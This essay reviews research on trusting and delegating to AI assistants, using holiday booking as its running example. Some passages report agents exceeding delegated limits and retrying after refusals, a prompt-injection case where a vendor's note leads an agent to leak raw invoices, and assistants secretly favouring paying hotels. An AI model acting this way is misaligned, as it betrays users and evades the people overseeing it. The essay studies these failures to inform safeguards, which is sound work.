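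The reasons an assistant gives can be much better evidence than the feeling they produce, if you check some of them. If it rejects a flat because the lease forbids pets, you can read the lease. But when an assistant makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, hardly anyone could check more than a few.

### What people delegate in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over decisions that matter to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for cases of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

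The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs (reality distortion), value judgments that aren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or actions that don't fit their values (action distortion). A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the main results concern the *potential* for distortion. For example, a user who asks an AI whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict has let it make a moral judgment for her, but she might have reached the same verdict herself.

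To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose measure of agreement on a four-level scale, because it counts a rating of moderate as close enough when the human chose mild.

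Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

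The conversations closest to delegation involved action distortion. Some users had Claude write romantic messages for them, with emojis and instructions about when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They appeared to send the messages with little or no change and came back for more. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that action distortion had actually happened in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so.

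Not all of this is necessarily overtrust. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't fit your values. A shy person who asks for help with a message, for example, may end up saying what she meant all along. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't learn how the relationship turned out.

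The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their own values. People seem to recognize a message they regret more easily than a false belief. An assistant could therefore keep a high approval rating while misleading its users, and training it on such ratings might make this worse. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, scores from a model of the kind used in training neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

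The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell why. Users may have come to trust AI more or become more willing to discuss personal problems. As the models improved, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

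These figures are for one company's product, and users of other assistants may behave differently. Phang and colleagues combined a similar method with a randomised trial in a study of ChatGPT, but they looked at emotional well-being, not at who was making the decisions. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found a clear lasting benefit to well-being. One is *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, by Luettgau and colleagues. Unlike usage records, a trial can compare people who received advice with people who didn't.

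### What is wrong with automation bias

Following a machine's advice isn't wrong in itself, even if the advice is sometimes bad. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deferring can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on a task whose results they can't verify in a reasonable time. They distinguish two kinds of automation bias by how the user treats evidence against the advice.

In *weak* automation bias, the user doesn't look at readily available evidence, as when the medical students looked up too little about the drugs. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as negligence when the stakes are high. In *strong* automation bias, the user sees contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues find this troubling for two main reasons. It interferes with people's autonomy, because those who keep overruling their own assessment may stop seeing themselves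 as entitled to decide. It also conflicts with a professional's duty to exercise human judgment in decisions that seriously affect others.

The second reason is weak for a holiday that only you will take. Unlike a doctor treating patients, you don't owe anyone your own judgment about your hotel. The worry about autonomy could still apply, though more to someone who needs an AI's permission to end a relationship than to someone who lets it choose a flight.

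One objection is that strong automation bias may not be a bias. If the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment were unsure of their estimates and knew that the AI had a good record, switching to its answer might have been sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a person's self-confidence is irrelevant. They consider trust excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual performance warrants, and researchers can check this by seeing whether people's decisions were right.

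This reply seems to judge the pathologists by information they didn't have. Overtrust depends on the evidence they had, not on the outcome, so a wrong result alone can't show that a particular switch was biased.

The same paper gives a better example. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the AI's data underrepresent gig workers, but he defers to it because it has usually been accurate. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because he has a specific reason to doubt the AI about this applicant. He would be trusting it too much even if the applicant later defaulted.

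People can also follow a machine without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour well. They preferred to use the tools anyway because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A researcher who recorded only their final choices would have wrongly concluded that they trusted the tools.

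### Why a friend's choice can go unchecked

A pilot who follows the checklist without looking at the instruments and a diner who lets a friend order without looking at the menu both skip a check, yet the diner's trust may be justified. The friend isn't necessarily more accurate than a machine, since recommender systems were better than friends and spouses at predicting which jokes people would like. Feeling understood can't be what separates the diner from the pilot either, because flattery also produces that feeling.

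One difference is that your past dinners could have revealed a friend who doesn't know your taste. Suppose that a friend who knows your taste orders a good dinner 90 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't does so 60 per cent of the time. Ten good dinners in a row are then about 58 times as likely with the first friend (0.9¹⁰ / 0.6¹⁰). You never inspected her orders beforehand, but you ate every one, so a poor match would almost certainly have shown by now. Ten smooth hotel bookings, by contrast, couldn't have exposed an assistant that favours commissions.

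The dinners are much weaker evidence for trusting your friend if your friend influenced your opinion of them. The same is true of an assistant that describes its bookings so persuasively that you come home pleased with a mediocre hotel.

The diner must also be ready to look at the menu again, just as Nguyen's climber would question a frayed rope. If you are allergic to shellfish, you can let a friend order for years without checking and still object when she orders prawns. Eating them because her choices had always been good before would be trusting her too much. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine made the same mistake, as their instruments showed that engine was fine.

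## Evidence and design that could make trust earned

Before letting an AI assistant make choices unchecked, you would want evidence that it is competent, that its choices fit your values, that it is loyal to you, that it stays within what you delegated, and that your trust in it would fall if it failed. Evidence for one of these rarely establishes another.

### Competence

A developer can test an assistant on thousands of bookings, and every customer can use the results, but only for the kind of task tested. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent that carried out everyday tasks in a simulation. Working alone, the agent booked a return flight between London and Amsterdam correctly 98 per cent of the time, but arranged a week in Japan correctly only 6 per cent of the time. Its plan for Japan was sound, but it usually selected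 an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is outdated, so these rates don't apply to current assistants, but the gap between them is still a good reason not to infer skill with itineraries from skill with flights.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should make claims precise enough for outsiders to prove wrong, and publish the evidence. For example, a developer could claim that the name on the ticket matches the passport in at least 999 out of 1,000 bookings, rather than that its assistant is reliable. The paper suggests that such evidence can largely replace trust in the developer, though it adds that a claim isn't true just because testers failed to refute it. It also recommends that developers keep monitoring assistants after release, since people use them in ways that nobody tested.

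### Testing fit by choosing first

Other customers' results are much less useful for judging whether an assistant's choices fit *your* values. For that you need a held-out test, in which you choose first and hide your choice from the assistant so that it can't just agree with you. The assistant then chooses from the same options, and you compare the two choices.

Suppose the assistant really misses 5 per cent of the time. The chance that it matches you 59 times in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. After 58 matches it would still be slightly over 5 per cent. So 59 matches without a miss rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. In general, you need the smallest n for which

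(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

where m is the miss rate you want to rule out. For a miss rate of 1 per cent, n is 299. If you allow one miss, you need 93 cases instead of 59 to rule out 5 per cent.

This confidence level describes the test rather than the assistant, and means that an assistant with a 5 per cent miss rate would pass less than one time in twenty. A much better assistant, with a 1 per cent miss rate, would still have only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss.

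The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones you will later delegate. Ten hotels booked from the same instructions are closer to one case than to ten, because a single misreading could make all ten bookings wrong. Similarly, 59 bookings at city hotels provide hardly any evidence about booking a mountain hut.

You also have to decide what counts as a miss. If you would change your mind about one pair of hotels in ten on a different day, even an assistant that copied your taste perfectly would match your choices 59 times in a row only about once in 500 attempts. It seems better to mark every hotel you would be happy with before seeing the assistant's pick, and to count a miss only when it picks one you didn't mark. You then need a comparison, such as always taking the most popular hotel, because if you would be happy with 19 hotels out of 20, an assistant that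 picked at random would miss only 5 per cent of the time.

At three holidays a year, you would need almost 20 years to collect 59 real cases. You could judge 59 pairs of hotels from their listings in half an hour, at 30 seconds a pair, although people may choose differently when spending money. The digital twins, the closest thing researchers have tried, did poorly at telling one person from another, so until you test an assistant, you have little reason to assume it would pass.

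### Learning by delegating repeatedly

You can also learn about an assistant by using it, so it makes sense to start with choices where mistakes do little harm and delegate more as its record improves. Suppose you think it equally likely that an assistant mishandles 1 per cent of ordinary bookings or 20 per cent. After ten good bookings, there is about an 89 per cent chance that you have the more reliable one. If the eleventh goes wrong, that chance drops to about 30 per cent, and you should probably go back to checking.

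Learning this way, you find out whether your room was pleasant, but not whether you would have preferred one the assistant passed over. To correct for this, you could pick one decision in ten at random and choose first, as in the held-out test. This would give you 59 comparisons after 590 decisions, which is feasible for groceries but not for holidays.

Trial and error fails as a way to judge an assistant when choices are rare and important. If you move five times in your life and use an assistant to choose each flat, one that makes a serious mistake in one choice out of twenty will still get all five right 77 per cent of the time. A perfect record would therefore hardly distinguish it from an assistant that never errs. If it does fail, you will find out after signing the lease, with few moves left in which to apply what you learned.

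An assistant's record on your small decisions may not carry over to large ones. A percentage commission that is too small to affect its choice of a €90 room might be large enough to affect its choice of a €9,000 cruise.

Herrmann and colleagues showed that delegating can be worthwhile in one context but not in another, so the evidence should come from the context in which you plan to delegate. If an assistant's wider reach lets it take on problems you have never faced, such as the high-stakes automated negotiations they mention, you will have no relevant past choices of your own to test it against.

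### Loyalty, disclosure and fiduciary duties

Gabriel and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access to her. She might enjoy every trip and never notice. A held-out test might not expose the arrangement either, if the payments only affect the choice between hotels she likes about equally.

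The easiest remedy is disclosure. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes that an assistant declare a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person would think its ownership, finances or political incentives had compromised it. For example, if payday lenders fund a platform, its assistant should mention this when someone asks about small-business loans. If the conflict could harm the user badly enough, the assistant might decline to answer and explain why.

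A notice that some hotels pay commission doesn't show how much the payments affected the ranking. It would be more useful to know how large a price cut would have raised a hotel's ranking as much as its commission did.

Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which goes beyond disclosure and legally requires them to act in the client's best interests. Erickson writes that conversational AI currently has no such duty to its users, so it could put an advertiser ahead of a user without the user knowing. General consumer law still restricts companies from misleading customers, but a company can avoid misleading a customer without trying to find them the best hotel.

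Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, suggests that a duty of loyalty would require an AI agent to do more than follow the user's instructions. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two sellers of the same product but doesn't choose the cheaper one. The purchase is within budget, but under agency law this still counts as a harm because the user didn't get the full benefit of the agent's work. A company could also violate this duty by giving the agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

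Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers already owe a fiduciary obligation to people who use their assistants over long periods. His main reason is that a company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned invites users to rely on it. Fiduciary law can treat such an invitation as binding even if the contract disclaims it. A single search for a flight probably wouldn't create this duty, but months of use with stored preferences and personal details would.

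Lange argues that the developer breaches its duty by making decisions under a conflict of interest, even if nobody gets hurt. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture she profits from and is at fault even if the venture succeeds. This standard suits holiday bookings because a traveller could rarely prove that she would have enjoyed another hotel more.

Lange takes a three-level rule from fiduciary law. The developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that the developer's judgment isn't affected. If neither is possible, it must stop the conflicted activity. A booking company could eliminate its conflict by taking no money from hotels. It might neutralise the conflict by charging every hotel the same flat fee, since a percentage would favour expensive rooms, and by keeping payment data away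 from the people who train the ranking.

Lange thinks conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise in AI than in financial advice, because developers may train a system directly on how long users stay engaged. A hotel commission seems easier to remove than the effects of such training, unless the company has already trained the assistant on years of bookings influenced by commissions.

Critics of similar proposals for online platforms doubt that a company can be loyal to users if its business depends on a conflict of interest with them. They also ask how anyone could enforce a fiduciary duty to so many people, and worry that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. Lange limits his proposal to long-term assistants and presents it as an addition to regulation, which answers the worry about displacement better than the other two.

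Erickson considers the objection that a fiduciary assistant would be overbearing, such as by refusing to discuss the best vape because vaping is unhealthy. He thinks the assistant should warn the user but still provide the information. The friend who orders you a salad because of your cholesterol raises the same problem, which a duty to serve your "best interests" doesn't settle.

### Independent audits

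Gabriel and colleagues warn that companies improve their reputations immediately by promising loyalty in their own policies, but face few consequences for breaking those promises. They therefore want regulators, auditors and other outsiders to check whether companies keep them. Lange says reviewers assessing whether a developer monitors harm adequately would need access to its training data and monitoring systems, the authority to publish what they find, and no commercial ties to the developer.

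Auditing loyalty has an advantage over testing fit, because an auditor can use searches from many travellers. Suppose she runs 299 pairs of searches that differ only in the commission, and the recommendation never changes. She could then rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that the commission changes 1 per cent or more of such recommendations. Language models can answer identical searches differently, so she would also have to repeat some searches unchanged to see how often this happens. The shopping experiments with sponsored labels and product positions show that outsiders can run tests of this kind.

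### Staying within what you delegated

Some limits don't depend on the assistant's judgment, such as a card that declines anything over €500 or a block on access to your email. Such limits aren't enough, though. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than expected without leaving the workspace they were allowed to use. One practitioner said that after he or she refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and it was unclear to the practitioner whether the agent still respected the limit.

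The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that a harmful request can look harmless. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious text in a vendor's note then leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a report. When the agent asks permission to send the report to the auditor, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

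They tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
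| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Showing people more information helped, but the fullest prompts took at least twice as long as the short one and were much more tiring. Reorganising the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people would probably be less alert if only one in a thousand were.

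Frequent prompts can also weaken the oversight they are meant to provide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and links 80 of them to automatic approval. Some users had switched on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue, not growing trust. Developers could therefore be wrong to treat it as evidence of confidence.

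Asking people to check at better moments may help more than asking them more often. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. People checked either only at the end or at points along the way, selected using a model to minimise the expected total time. Checking along the way cut completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

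One early mistake can ruin everything built on it. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98 per cent of the time, it will complete all 20 without error only 67 per cent of the time. If it books the wrong week at step 2, you would much rather find out before it reserves the car, the ferry and four restaurants. But checking every step can be worse than not delegating at all, and one participant in an earlier part of the study said they would rather do the work themselves.

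Checking can also make results worse. He et al. let some participants edit the agent's plan, some supervise its actions, and some do both. The table shows the agent's success rate on three of the six tasks.

| Task | Agent alone | User supervises actions | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Weekday alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Week in Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

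Supervising helped with the trip to Japan, where people could reject an unsuitable itinerary. Editing the plan for the alarms did harm, because the plan was already correct. Involvement in planning also made the work more demanding and frustrating, and people who both planned and supervised needed about ten extra minutes in a study designed to take 30. Being involved in planning didn't make people better at judging plans. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, at most 21 per cent distrusted any of the three flawed ones.

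It seems sensible for agents to ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 computer science students, irreversibility affected whether the students wanted to approve an action more than the stakes did. The study also describes "delegation regret", which arises when an agent does more than the user meant to authorise. Because the sample was small and the documents were invented, the result is mainly a reason to run a larger trial.

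Another approach is to question the agent itself. *SEAM* (2026) reports tests in which researchers stopped agents at the final page of a task and asked them whether to submit it. This reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and legitimate completions by less than 3 points. The reduction in harmful confirmations was 17 to 27 points when the fact that made the action harmful was on the final page, but almost zero when the agent had read it several steps earlier, in the email with the request. A booking assistant should therefore repeat your restrictions, such as "no stairs" or "nothing non-refundable", on the payment page, where both you and the assistant can check them.

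### Helping people notice failures

A failure can lower your trust only if you notice it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people read a language model's advice more carefully. The 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. They each answered alone, saw advice that was bad as often as it was good, and answered again.

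One group saw plain advice from GPT-4o. The others saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, with coloured highlights on words the model was less certain of, or with the final answer left for the reader to work out. These results cover only the logic questions, and only cases where people had first disagreed with the advice.

| Form of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Difference |
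|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes made people follow bad advice less often, but only the reminder significantly improved how well they told good advice from bad. None significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. On the estimation task, none helped people tell good advice from bad, and leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the question. People found all three versions less helpful than plain advice. On the logic questions, they gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

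The reminder in this trial did change behaviour on the logic questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, understates the reminder's effect when it concludes from the trial that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. However, each person answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to start ignoring a message they see constantly.

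The trial can't show whether deciding first helps, because every participant did. Bo and colleagues required it because they thought people who see the advice immediately are less engaged and may rely on it too much. For a traveller, deciding first works better as an occasional test than as a habit, since someone who has already chosen a hotel has little left to delegate.

Explanations can help if they expose mistakes. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. For example, a user might doubt a hotel recommendation that praises the quiet rooms and then mentions a nightclub downstairs, but a consistent explanation of a bad choice wouldn't expose the mistake in this way.

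An assistant could also abstain, handing a decision back when it is unsure. Suppose it would get 90 of 100 bookings right, and it hands back 20 that include 8 of its 10 mistakes. Only 2 of the remaining 80 will be wrong, or 2.5 per cent. If it hands back 20 at random, the error rate among the rest will stay at about 10 per cent, even though you made 20 decisions yourself. So abstention is worthwhile only if the assistant's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well, which a developer can measure.

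Being able to reverse a decision protects you when every other check has failed. If a refundable room costs €315 and a non-refundable one €300, the refundable rate is worth paying for once the chance that you will want to cancel is above about 5 per cent (15/315). But it only protects you from mistakes you notice before the cancellation deadline. You can spot a wrong date in the confirmation email, but you usually won't discover that the neighbourhood is dull until you arrive, when it is too late to cancel.

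### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

All these trials assume that people's trust should match how trustworthy the system is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that this aim, known as trust calibration, is too narrow for many decisions. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool tells her, correctly, that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter her from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was accurate, but the tool had told her only which path was shorter. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

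Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which you know the options and what could happen, from large-world problems, in which you may not. To measure whether trust is calibrated, you need a correct answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options, and a large-world problem may have none of these. While deciding, people often work out what they want, and an AI can change what that is.

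They also treat delegating as only one way to handle uncertainty. Others, which they take from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, include following a rule, moving in small steps and simply picking. They think an AI should help people work out their goals and choose a strategy, not only offer answers for them to accept or reject.

This argument shows a limit of the held-out test. If you don't yet know whether you want a holiday to rest or to see your cousins, your first choice is a poor standard for judging the assistant's. But trust still matters when the assistant helps you think. The hiker would still have to decide whether to believe its forecast, and whether it had left out an option that mattered. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to using it as the general aim. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

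They admit that judging the process is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision successful. A company could also defend almost any bad recommendation by saying that the process was sound. Records of outcomes are imperfect, but they make that excuse harder to sustain.

### Which holiday decisions to hand over

For the holiday-booking assistant, each kind of decision needs its own evidence.

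| Decision | Evidence you would want | What you could hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight you have specified | A large, independently checked record of correct bookings by the current model | Booking and payment, up to a spending limit |
| Choosing an ordinary hotel | The same record, a held-out test of your taste and an audit of commissions | Choice and payment, at refundable rates |
| Paying for something non-refundable | The same evidence, plus your restrictions repeated on the payment page | Everything except the final approval |
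| Planning a trip with a parent just out of hospital | Checked facts about stairs, distances and nearby doctors | The search, but not the choice |
| Deciding whether to travel, and why | No record of matches could settle this | Help with thinking it through |

An assistant needs to be tested on how well it judges your taste before it chooses a hotel for you, but not before it books a flight you have already specified. Even if it does well on that test, the commissions still need to be audited. If nobody has audited them, you could let the assistant remove hotels that break your stated requirements and then choose from the rest yourself.

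Even if the assistant has an excellent record, it may have no information about your father's refusal to use a wheelchair in public, so it's worth asking him about your trip together.

It also helps to decide in advance which failures would make you take a decision back. One hotel with a noisy lift should lower your trust a little. A hidden commission or a payment you never authorised is more serious, even if the hotel was lovely, because it gives you a reason to doubt the bookings that seemed to go well. If the developer replaces the model, it is safer to return to small, refundable bookings until you have tested the new one.
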